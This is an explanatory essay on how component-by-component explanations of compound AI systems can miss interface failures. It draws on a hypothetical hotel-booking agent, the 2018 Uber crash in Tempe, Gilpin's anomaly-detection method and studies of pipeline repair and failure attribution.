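# Do layered explanations of composed AI systems hide failures between components?

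## What a layered explanation is and how it could miss a failure

A *composed AI system* is one in which models, tools, memory and ordinary code pass results to one another. Examples include a chatbot that searches the web before it answers and a car in which one program recognises objects and another decides when to brake. Engineers more often call these compound AI systems. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a post on AIhub, defined them as having "multiple interacting components", such as repeated calls to models, retrievers or external tools, and argued that the best results in AI increasingly came from such systems.

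A *component* is one part of the system with its own inputs, outputs and stated job. An *interface* is what passes between two components, together with what each assumes about the other. These assumptions are easy to forget because they are not passed along with the data. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025) write a compound system as f(L, C, D) in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*. L is the set of large language models (models that produce text), C is the set of other components, each with a function, an output and parameters, and D is the design that connects them. Someone could describe every member of L and C correctly without describing D.

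A *layered explanation* explains each level of a system's behaviour by the stated jobs of the components below it, without examining how those components work. An example is "The assistant reserved the room because the planner requested a reservation, the retriever supplied the date and the booking tool booked the room." Most people would accept this explanation, but such an account may be right about every component and still hide why a system failed.

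### A small agent and a wrong date

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools step by step. For example, a hotel-booking agent might have three components. The planner, a language model, splits a request into steps and passes results along. The retriever looks up facts in stored documents. The booking tool, which is ordinary code, reserves rooms.

A user asks for a room on the night of a conference. The retriever finds "5 March" in the conference programme and returns 05/03, day first. The planner copies 05/03 into its call to the booking tool. The tool reads dates in the American order, month first, so it reserves a room for 3 May and returns "confirmed, 05/03". The planner forwards the confirmation, and a user who also writes the day first sees nothing odd.

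Over a year of 365 days, the mismatch has three outcomes. On 221 dates the day number is 13 or higher, so it cannot be a month and the tool rejects the date with a visible error. The other 144 dates, the first twelve days of each month, are valid in either order. Twelve of these (1 January, 2 February and so on to 12 December) mean the same day both ways. The remaining 132 dates, 36% of the year, produce a booking for the wrong day with no error.

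Both components pass their own tests. The retriever's test supplies a programme dated 5 March and checks for 05/03. The tool's test submits 03/05 and checks for a reservation on 5 March. Running both tests on every date in the calendar would not reveal the mismatch, because each test uses its own component's date format.

In practice, 221 rejections would prompt somebody to investigate within days. But some date parsers, as a common convenience, silently try the other order when one fails, which removes that warning. pandas, a Python data library, relied on such a parser, and *PDEP-4*, the proposal to change this, cited the severity of the bugs that could result. If the booking tool also tried both orders, the 221 rejections would become correct bookings, but the 132 wrong bookings would stay wrong and the system would never produce an error.

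This is an *interface failure*: a system failure in which each component does its stated job, but what passes between them, or what one assumes of another, is wrong. Safety engineers knew the pattern long before language models. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an example. The landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, the software treated the signals as touchdown, and it shut the engines down too early. The programmers had followed what others told them the signals would mean. Legs and software both performed correctly. (The lander sent back no data from its descent, so this is the likeliest reconstruction and not an observation.)

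In the more famous loss of a sister craft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, one component broke a written requirement. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the existing interface documentation required metric units, but a piece of ground software delivered thruster data in pound-seconds, which put the navigators' figures out by a factor of 4.45. Strictly, then, this was a different kind of failure, though people often describe it as the same kind, with one team working in English units and the other in metric. The hotel agent's retriever would be at fault in the same way if anyone had written down that dates must pass month first. Whether something counts as an interface failure therefore depends partly on what was written down, and the line will often be hard to draw when a component's stated job is a few sentences of prose.

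Specifying the interfaces between components in more detail helps, but only partly. Developers who chain prompts together already specify the output format that each step must produce, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes. But a format such as "two digits, a slash, two digits" doesn't settle whether 03/05 means 5 March or 3 May. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, gave one agent the same information about its tools in three forms: free text, a formal schema (a machine-checkable description of valid input), and a schema with structured error messages. The schemas reduced calls that broke the interface's rules, but did not reduce well-formed calls with the wrong meaning. This is weak evidence on its own, because the study was a small pilot with a single model that completed none of its tasks under any condition.

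Other work supports this. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts failed agent runs into seven recurring types, three of which are silent, including wrong arguments. *SHIELDA* (2025), a catalogue of errors in agent workflows, includes a case similar to the hotel booking. A search tool for medical papers was asked for papers from 2020, misread the date filter, and returned a validly formatted reply with publications from 2024.

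### Why people explain in layers anyway

People explain components by their stated jobs partly because nobody can attend to everything. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) points out that a person cannot think about even a program of a few hundred lines all at once. Nobody has all the relevant expertise either, so programmers build on libraries that other people wrote and treat them as black boxes. Some owners also keep their components closed to protect intellectual property or a commercial advantage. A company that rents a model from one supplier and a booking service from another may have only their stated jobs to use in an explanation.

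Another, more respectable reason for layering is that it often works. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked what entitles a scientist to treat an exceedingly complex part as elementary. He answered that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the interactions among their subsystems are weak but not negligible. At least approximately, each subsystem then behaves independently of the others in the short run and depends on them "in only an aggregate way" in the long run.

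Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The coefficient r<sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. It is large when the two share a partition inside one room, small when a room wall stands between them, and zero when they do not touch. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large coefficients in the table all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature after several hours, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. Once the temperature is even within each room, one thermometer per room is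 enough to describe everything that happens next.

A layered explanation gives one measurement for each component. It explains a system well if the components affect one another only through the quantity being measured.

Simon called near-decomposability "a rather strong property" that vanishingly few of all imaginable systems have. He still thought such systems were common in nature, partly because complex things evolve faster from stable parts. But he left open the possibility that the world looks hierarchic because we neither observe nor understand whatever is not hierarchic.

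The hotel agent breaks Simon's condition at the link from retriever to booking tool. The link is weak by volume, since it carries only five characters, but the tool depends on the order of two numbers rather than on an aggregate, and order is the kind of detail that the thermometer averages out. A small difference can also have a large effect. In the building, a small coefficient means a slow flow of heat, whereas swapping two numbers in the agent can move a booking by as much as 323 days (12 January becomes 1 December). *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on Simon's work, identifies this kind of non-linearity as a problem for near-decomposability. Simon himself had noticed that nerve cells and telephone wires allow "very specific strong interactions at great distances", and software interfaces are much more like telephone wires than like walls.

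Safety researchers describe the breakdown in terms that come from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Dulac and colleagues call a system tightly coupled when a change in one part rapidly affects many others, and interactively complex when its parts can interact in ways that nobody planned and that people cannot see or quickly understand. Both properties depend at least partly on design. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it by dividing the airspace into sectors, limiting and controlling the handoff of aircraft between sectors, and keeping enough distance between planes for a controller to correct a mistake. One could say that the designers made the system nearly decomposable, which makes a layered explanation of it more trustworthy.

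Researchers disagree about how much this counts against layered explanations of AI. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and argues that AI systems in use are typically too complex for "divide and conquer" analysis alone. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) go further, claiming that explanations of single components do not add up to an explanation of the whole system. They argue that a map of the pixels that mattered to a vision model and a log of tool calls cannot be measured on a common scale, and that a perception error at one step may appear as a failed action seven steps later. They conclude that some system failures cannot be reduced to the sum of component explanations.

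The hotel booking does not support that last claim. Anyone who knows both date conventions can work out the failure without looking inside either component. The layered explanation lacked two facts about the interface, and a better one could include them, for instance as a contract (a statement of what a component guarantees, and under which assumptions). There may be harder cases in which no list of conventions would be enough, but it takes evidence to show that a given failure is one of them.

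### Three ways to hide a failure

Suppose the agent's log shows only that the booking tool ran and returned "success". Neither 05/03 nor 3 May appears in it. The failure was *never recorded*, so no reader can recover it from the log. This may be common, since Zhu and colleagues write that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of intermediate states or of what agents send one another.

Suppose instead that the developers kept a full trace, the timed record of a run, which shows 05/03 leaving the retriever and a reservation for 3 May in the tool's database. The user receives a two-line summary saying that the assistant found the conference date and reserved a room. The failure was *recorded but left out of the summary*. The order of day and month is the kind of detail that, in Simon's general account, outlines tend to lose. An outline can include relations among the major parts and relations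 inside each part, but detail about how a subpart of one relates to a subpart of another "has no place in the outline and is likely to be lost".

Or the wrong date may be *shown but blamed on the wrong component*. An engineer sees a reservation for 3 May, knows that language models sometimes make things up, and concludes that the planner invented the date. The company buys a better model for the planner, but the new model copies 05/03 just as the old one did. This may well be the most harmful of the three, since people tend to stop looking once they have a satisfying explanation, whereas they can at least see that an empty log is empty.

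A fault inside a component that the explanation leaves closed is a different problem, though it is easy to confuse with these. Suppose the date formats agree, but the retriever picks up last year's programme and returns last year's date. The layered explanation reads exactly as before and the booking is wrong again, but this time the retriever has not done its stated job. A good enough test of the retriever alone would catch the error, but comparing the two date formats would not. One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine a flawless version of each component, which does precisely its stated job and no more. A flawless retriever would have found this year's programme. In the original example, the retriever and the tool already did their stated jobs, so flawless versions would still have produced the wrong booking.

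The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A fault inside a closed component is a reason to open that component, or at least to test it harder. Opening components one at a time may not help with an interface failure, so it makes sense to look at what passes between them instead.

Judging a real case requires answering four questions: what layered account existed, where the fault lay, whether the account showed it, and what revealed it. The first question matters because an explanation that nobody gave cannot have misled anyone. The last helps us avoid blaming layers too readily, since a fault exposed by an ordinary check of one component was probably not hidden between components. For the hotel agent, the layered account was the planner's summary and two sets of passing tests. The fault lay in an unwritten convention between the retriever and the booking tool. The account did not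 show the fault, and it was the receptionist who revealed it on the evening of 5 March.

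## The 2018 Uber crash: perception, path prediction and braking

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The report follows the system's outputs at intervals as short as a tenth of a second, so readers can see what passed from one component to the next.

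The car's perception component combined radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect objects and classify each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Path prediction estimated where each object would go. Motion planning set the car's speed and steering to avoid those paths, and a separate set of rules governed emergency braking.

### The last six seconds

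Radar first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet ahead of the car, which was doing 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way | Carry on |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the way | Carry on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the way | Carry on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the next lane to the left | Carry on |
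| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between static and along the left lane | Carry on; from 3.6, slow gently for a planned right turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not in the way | As before |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane | As before |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Static; partly in the car's lane | Steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in the way | Steering around her no longer possible; emergency declared, braking suppressed |
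| 0.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | As before | Suppression ends; alert sounds; gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The system predicted an object's path from its typical goal, which depended on its class, and its tracking history, the places where the system had already detected it. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to drive along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

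Whenever perception changed an object's class, path prediction discarded its tracking history. At 4.2 seconds, for example, the class changed from "other" to "vehicle". The software could not infer a direction from the one position it had left, so it predicted that the "vehicle" would stay put. Three tenths of a second later, with the class unchanged, it had built up a little history and predicted that the vehicle would drive along the left lane. Then the class changed again, and path prediction discarded that history too. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane throughout, and a few seconds of stored positions would have shown this.

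The lost history only partly explains the wrong predictions. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had some history but still predicted the wrong path, because vehicles and bicycles normally travel along lanes, not across them. Classifying the pedestrian correctly would have helped only somewhat, because the software assigned pedestrians no goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It might have predicted a crossing from her measured velocity, but only if perception had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

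At 1.2 seconds the system finally predicted a collision. By then it hardly needed a prediction, since she was already in the car's lane.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², or to increase its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to notice the danger and act, but got no alert when the suppression began. If the hazard remained after one second, the car would brake up to those limits, but only if that would prevent the collision. If it would not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact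 less severe.

These limits made late predictions much more dangerous. Within both limits, a car doing 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so it has to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. If path prediction had got her course right 2.6 seconds before impact, the system could have stopped the car within its ordinary braking limits, without triggering the suppression. The braking rules were tolerable if predictions usually came early enough. In Tempe the prediction came 0.9 seconds too late, and the rules then delayed braking by another second.

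The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's own braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, which weakens this result somewhat. However, the British firm Thatcham Research replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and also found that the standard car either avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

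Uber therefore removed a safeguard against one interface failure to avoid another. In a message that Driscoll (2019) quotes in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin had some sympathy with this decision. He noted that if both systems run, somebody has to analyse all their interactions, which can be a "monster task". But he thought using different frequencies would have been better, and Uber did that after the crash. It also worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority.

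### "Operating normally"

Two months after the crash, the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2018) described the whole self-driving system as "operating normally" when the car hit Herzberg, and noted that the system had logged no faults or diagnostic messages. The final report also notes that the system reported no sensor or system failures.

Suppose each component had logged its status two seconds before impact. The logs would have shown that radar and lidar were tracking an object, perception had assigned it one of the permitted classes, path prediction had produced a path for it according to its rules, and motion planning had confirmed that this path did not cross the car's own. A second later, they would have shown that the braking rules were suppressing braking, as designed. All of these entries would have been accurate, but none would have shown that the car was about to hit a pedestrian.

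Diagnostic checks would not even have revealed that perception had misclassified the pedestrian. They can detect a failed sensor or a crashed program, but they have no correct answer to compare a classification with. "Operating normally" therefore does not mean that each component did its job correctly, though it is easy to read it that way.

The preliminary report also listed the changing classifications, mentioned "varying expectations of future travel path", and explained that Uber had disabled emergency braking, so it would be unfair to say that it hid the failure behind this sentence. It did not give the rule that connected the classifications to the paths. That rule was part of the software's design, so even a complete record of outputs would have shown only its effects. Investigators worked out the mechanism by combining a playback of the sensor data, a timeline of every classification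 and predicted path, and a description of how path prediction worked.

### Probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip. It named three contributing failures at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also named two contributing factors outside Uber: the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

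There is strong evidence that the operator was not watching the road. She told investigators she had been attending to the system's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent it.

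Still, Uber had made her job harder. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely reviewed the footage. Its braking rules assumed that the operator was already watching. Assumptions about human reactions also matter in the Boeing 737 MAX case.

The discarded tracking history appears only in the body of the report, not in the probable cause, the 19 formal findings or the executive summary. The findings mention only the system's inability "to correctly classify and predict the path of the pedestrian". This was probably a reasonable choice for an agency whose recommendations concern safety management, since it expects experimental software to fail and wants other safeguards to catch the failures. But as a result, the most thorough public account of the crash leaves the interface out of its summary.

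### How far was it an interface failure?

One part of the crash fits the definition well. Perception reclassified the same object when its best estimate changed, but path prediction treated the change as a new object. Each behaviour makes sense alone, but together they discarded the evidence that the pedestrian was moving.

The crash as a whole doesn't pass the test of imagining a flawless version of each component, because flawless perception would have classified Herzberg as a pedestrian throughout, and path prediction might then have worked out that she was crossing. Perception failed if its job was to get the class right. But if its job was to provide the best available guess, changes of classification were part of normal operation and path prediction should have allowed for them. The second reading seems more realistic, because Uber expected errors when it designed its braking rules.

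The missing requirement was at least as important. Uber knew that pedestrians often cross roads between crosswalks. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet nobody had given the software a corresponding goal for jaywalkers. Ladkin thought a decent process for identifying hazards would have flagged both this gap and the resetting of trajectories.

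Accounts differ on whether the gap was in perception or path prediction. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* (2019) reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk, which would put the gap in perception. One passage of the NTSB's final report can be read the same way. However, the report's analysis states that the system could identify pedestrians but did not assign them a goal of jaywalking, which puts the gap in path prediction.

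Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. The car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The new path prediction kept an object's history when its class changed, but the software also classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and could assign her the goal of crossing. Because Uber changed all of these things together, the simulation cannot show how much the interface mattered or whether keeping the history would have been enough to prevent the collision.

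### Gilpin's proposal: make the subsystems compare reports

The computer scientist Leilani Gilpin used the crash to argue for explanations that cover more than one subsystem. Gilpin's short paper *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection* distinguishes two ways a complex system can fail: a subsystem doesn't do its intended job, or subsystems fail to work together. *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) argues that explaining a single subsystem is therefore inadequate, and proposes a hierarchy of subsystems that explain themselves in a common symbolic language.

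The fullest version is Gilpin's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020). Its method first translates each subsystem's output into simple statements, such as "this object is large" and "this object is moving". A monitor attached to each subsystem then checks these statements against commonsense rules and gives reasons for judging them reasonable or unreasonable. Finally, a program called a synthesizer compares the judgements and resolves conflicts using a ranked list of priorities, with passenger safety at the top.

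The central rule defines a threat without mentioning its class:

threat(x) ⇔ x is moving, and x is near the car, and x is large.

A passenger counts as safe if the car keeps the same velocity from one state to the next and neither state contains a threat. Under this rule it doesn't matter whether the car classifies Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown. Driscoll makes a similar suggestion in reply to Ladkin, asking why cars need to distinguish anything more than whether an object is dangerous to hit.

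Gilpin demonstrated the method on a simulated version of the crash with three subsystems: vision, lidar and "tactics" (steering, brakes and power). Vision switched between labelling the object a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Its monitor rated this unreasonable, because one object cannot be all three, and marked the vision output to be discounted. Lidar detected a large moving object, and tactics showed the car travelling fast and straight. Their monitors rated each of these outputs reasonable, but together the two violate the rule against threats. The synthesizer gave priority to lidar and produced the conclusion "The best option is to veer and slow down."

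This illustrates the idea well, but it is weak evidence that the method would have worked in Tempe. Gilpin wrote the switching classes into the vision data and adjusted the lidar data by hand, because the simulator could not show a pedestrian walking a bicycle. The thesis also relies on the preliminary report, which did not specify which sensor produced the changing classes. The final report attributes nearly all of them to lidar, the subsystem treated as steady in the demonstration. A monitor might still have detected the switching, but the synthesizer would have needed a reliable report of movement from another source.

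A second experiment used nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Gilpin scrambled the labels or sizes of about half the objects in each frame and measured how often the method judged them correctly. Accuracy was 85.6% when it reported every subsystem's errors, 88.9% when it always preferred one subsystem, and 93.5% with the safety priority. The share of missed errors fell from 7.3% to 1.7%. These are useful gains, but the inserted errors were wrong outputs from individual components, so the experiment provides little evidence about interface failures.

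The method also needs a lot of information in advance. Somebody has to describe the system's structure, build a monitor for each component, write the rules and rank the priorities. At least two subsystems must report on the same thing, or there is nothing to compare. The translation into a common language must also be right. In the hotel example, the translator would expose the conflict between 5 March and 3 May if it read the booking tool's dates month first, as the tool does. If the translator's developer had assumed the day came first, it would turn both dates into 5 March, and the reports would agree.

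### Later work

Researchers have since tried to make Gilpin's approach less dependent on handwritten rules. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) prompts a language model to act as a car's fault monitor and assess whether each observed object could cause unsafe behaviour. The model can flag, for instance, a green balloon that the car might mistake for a green traffic light. But it works from a list of objects that the perception system has already labelled, so it would probably not have flagged "a vehicle in the left lane".

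*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) is closer to the problem in Tempe, because it checks how errors in path prediction affect planning. The detector estimates a distribution of the planner's future costs, which are high when a collision is likely, and raises an alarm when the actual cost falls in the extreme upper part of that distribution. It might catch a pedestrian who keeps turning up closer to the car's path than predicted, but it might not do so in time.

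Two papers from 2026 focus on explaining failures after they happen. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies a formal theory of causation to a simulated car controlled by a neural network. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) addresses systems with black-box components, often from third parties, and distinguishes necessary from sufficient explanations. A necessary explanation identifies elements of the failed run whose removal would have avoided the failure, while a sufficient one identifies elements that are enough to reproduce it. Computing either exactly becomes intractable as the number of inputs grows, so the paper develops a faster method for finding necessary explanations.

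Neither kind requires anyone to look inside the components, an advantage over Gilpin's method. In a case like Tempe, however, such an analysis might show that the changing classifications were necessary for the crash without identifying the rule that made them dangerous. An engineer could then spend months making perception more stable without changing path prediction.

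## A pipeline of models: finding the faulty part by repairing or disturbing it

In a chain of models, each model works on the output of the one before it. When the final output is wrong, engineers usually ask which model to fix. This assumes that one model caused the failure. Much of the work on failure attribution in agent logs rests on the same assumption. Engineers can correct one model's output by hand and see whether the final result improves, or disturb the system's input and see which models' outputs change. Both methods can find a faulty model, but they can miss a fault that exists only in a combination of models. In some systems, improving one model makes the final result worse.

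### Repairing a captioning system by hand

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that captions photographs. The system, one of the winners of a 2015 competition, had three components. A visual detector chose words that fitted the photograph, using a vocabulary of 1,000, and gave each chosen word a confidence score. A language model, which never received the photograph, turned these words into 500 likely sentences. A reranker then compared the sentences with the photograph and picked the best match.

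The layered account of the system consisted of this description and the components' scores. For one photograph with no blender in it, the system wrote "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. A reader could see all this from the scores but still not know which component to fix.

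*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) contrasts the captioning system with a program that computes taxes. Each part of the tax program has a specification, so its output is either right or wrong for the input it received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault is in the part that computed the income. The captioning system differs because nobody has a comparable specification for "a plausible sentence".

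Nushi and colleagues therefore measured the effect of repairing each component. They paid crowdworkers to judge the captions of 1,000 photographs and to correct the components' outputs. Workers added and removed words on the detector's list, marked clumsy or nonsensical sentences from the language model for deletion, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed the corrections back into the system, ran the remaining components and had workers judge the new captions.

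| Repair | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, all repairs | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to help most, but improving the reranker helped more.

This experiment comes close to testing the system with flawless components. Repairing all three cut the share of unsatisfactory captions from 42.2% to 13.1%, which suggests that most failures came from errors inside components. That may overestimate the components' share, because the workers who repaired the reranker were choosing the final caption and could compensate for faults elsewhere. The remaining 13.1% can't all be attributed to interface failures either, because workers could delete bad sentences but not write better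 ones, and the system had no word for some things in the photographs, such as a guitar.

Correcting only the activities did not help. The drop from 57.8% to 57.1% amounts to seven photographs and might be chance, but workers also rated the language of the captions slightly lower, at 4.43 out of 5 instead of 4.51. Even with the right activities, the language model sometimes produced sentences such as "A woman holding an office".

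A photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses shows more clearly how a repair can make a caption worse. The detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". With a corrected list, it described "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear" on top of a keyboard. The language model gave a low probability to teddy bears in glasses, so it added a person to wear them. The detector's list was now correct, and the language model had produced a likely sentence, which was its stated job. A better reranker might have rejected the sentence, but nothing in the layered account suggested that a more accurate list could lead to a worse caption. The researchers discovered this only by making the repair and running the system again.

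*Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018), a follow-up, examined what was hidden by the average scores. Workers were satisfied with every caption in a group of photographs of vegetables, but with only 45.5% of the captions in a group showing men with phones, ties and hats. The detector reported a cat in 20% of all photographs, although only 3.8% contained one.

The researchers also looked for signals that could predict a bad caption. The most informative signal available inside the system was the detector's highest confidence in any word in the final caption. This signal combines the first component's scores with the last component's choice, so an engineer who reviewed each component separately would not see it.

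### Errors that cancel

Sometimes a component relies on another component's errors. Suppose a detector always counts two people too many, so it reports 12 when there are 10. The next model learned from this detector's counts, so it subtracts 2 and gets the right answer. If an engineer finds the error and installs a perfect detector, the system will report 8, because the next model still subtracts 2.

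| | Next model subtracts 2 | Next model subtracts nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector (12) | 10 | 12 |
| Perfect detector (10) | 8 | 10 |

The system works if the engineer replaces both components or neither, but replacing just one makes the count wrong by two. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warn in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that models that correct other models can create an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single component more accurate harms the system.

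Retraining the next model would solve the problem here, because it would learn to subtract nothing. But retraining doesn't always help. Suppose two sensors measure the distances to the near and far ends of a parked lorry, and a program subtracts one from the other to get its length. On a hot day both sensors read 2 metres too far, reporting 22 and 32 metres instead of 20 and 30, so the length still comes out correctly as 10 metres. If we replace only the near-end sensor with a perfect one, the length comes out as 12. If the error changes unpredictably from day to day, retraining can't teach the program how much to subtract.

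In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) use the term "self-defeating improvement" for cases where one model gets better on its own test but a model that depends on it gets worse, even after retraining. They constructed an example in which errors cancel out, and also found such cases in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians.

In that system, one model compared images from two cameras to estimate disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the images and indicates the point's distance. Other models used these estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. Training the disparity model differently cut its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. But after retraining, one car detector's average precision (a standard measure of detection accuracy) fell from 39.91 to 38.75, and another's fell by a similar amount. One pedestrian detector's average precision fell from 34.42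 to 27.64, while another's barely changed.

Cancelling errors were probably not the cause. The new disparity model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate further away, where most of the cars were. The car detectors needed good long-range estimates, and the disparity model's average score did not measure long-range accuracy separately. This fits the definition of an interface failure fairly well. For pedestrians, the problem was probably that noisier long-range data made training harder. When the researchers trained the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the new disparity model improved both detectors.

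Better components can also improve a system. With perfect disparity estimates, the first car detector's score rose to 68.06.

### Disturbing the input: SETA

Repairing outputs by hand is slow and requires people who know the right answer. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, propose a method that does not need correct answers. It disturbs the input, for example by adding fog to an image, and checks whether each module's output stays consistent. One rule might be that fog must not make new objects appear.

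SETA represents each module as a state, q<sub>i</sub> = (f<sub>i</sub>, R<sub>i</sub>, S<sub>i</sub>):

- f<sub>i</sub> is the model, which turns the module's input into an output.
- R<sub>i</sub> is the routing function, which determines which modules run next and what data they receive.
- S<sub>i</sub> is the scoring function, which compares the module's outputs for the original and disturbed inputs. It equals 1 if they satisfy all the module's rules and 0 if they break any.

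SETA runs the system on both inputs and records each run as an execution trace, a tree of the modules that ran, with their inputs and outputs. It then multiplies the modules' scores. The product is 1 only if every module passes, and any other value counts as a system failure.

The failure contribution FC<sub>i</sub> is the share of system failures in which module i broke a rule. The attribution coefficient divides this by the total for all m modules:

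α<sub>i</sub> = FC<sub>i</sub> / (FC<sub>1</sub> + … + FC<sub>m</sub>)

If a detector breaks a rule in 80 of 100 failures and a sign reader in 40, their coefficients are 0.8/1.2 = 0.67 and 0.4/1.2 = 0.33. In practice, the algorithm also adds to a module's count if the module runs on only one of the two inputs.

Chowdhury and D'Souza tried SETA on three systems, but only one was really a chain. This was a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. Its detector finds objects such as signals and speed signs and sends some of them to one of five specialised classifiers, only two of which ran during the test. The detector had the highest coefficient for each of the ten disturbances reported. For fog, its coefficient was 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier.

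These results are hard to interpret. The coefficients should add up to 1 by definition, but the published ones add up to between 0.10 and 1.05, depending on the disturbance. The test also had no known faults to check the coefficients against.

Another test used three image classifiers that ran side by side. SETA estimated their accuracy to within two percentage points. It misidentified the weakest, but the bottom two had almost identical true accuracies (79.84% and 80.00%). The remaining test measured how consistently text-recognition software read distorted images.

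Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their coefficients show correlation rather than causation, that the handwritten rules may be incomplete, and that a limited set of disturbances could give misleading results. Their method also assumes that the disturbances have independent effects, which may not be true in tightly coupled systems.

SETA has a more basic problem with interface failures, because it counts a failure only when some module breaks its own rule. Suppose someone rewords the request to the hotel agent. The retriever again returns 05/03 and the booking tool again reserves 3 May. Every component is consistent, so the system scores 1 even though the guest has no room. A rule comparing the dates at both ends would catch the error, but someone would have to anticipate the date format problem to write that rule.

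### Dividing the blame

A different formula might do better, such as the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. It measures the difference each component makes when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the components. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies it to the modules of a language-model agent, on the grounds that testing every subset of modules captures their joint effects.

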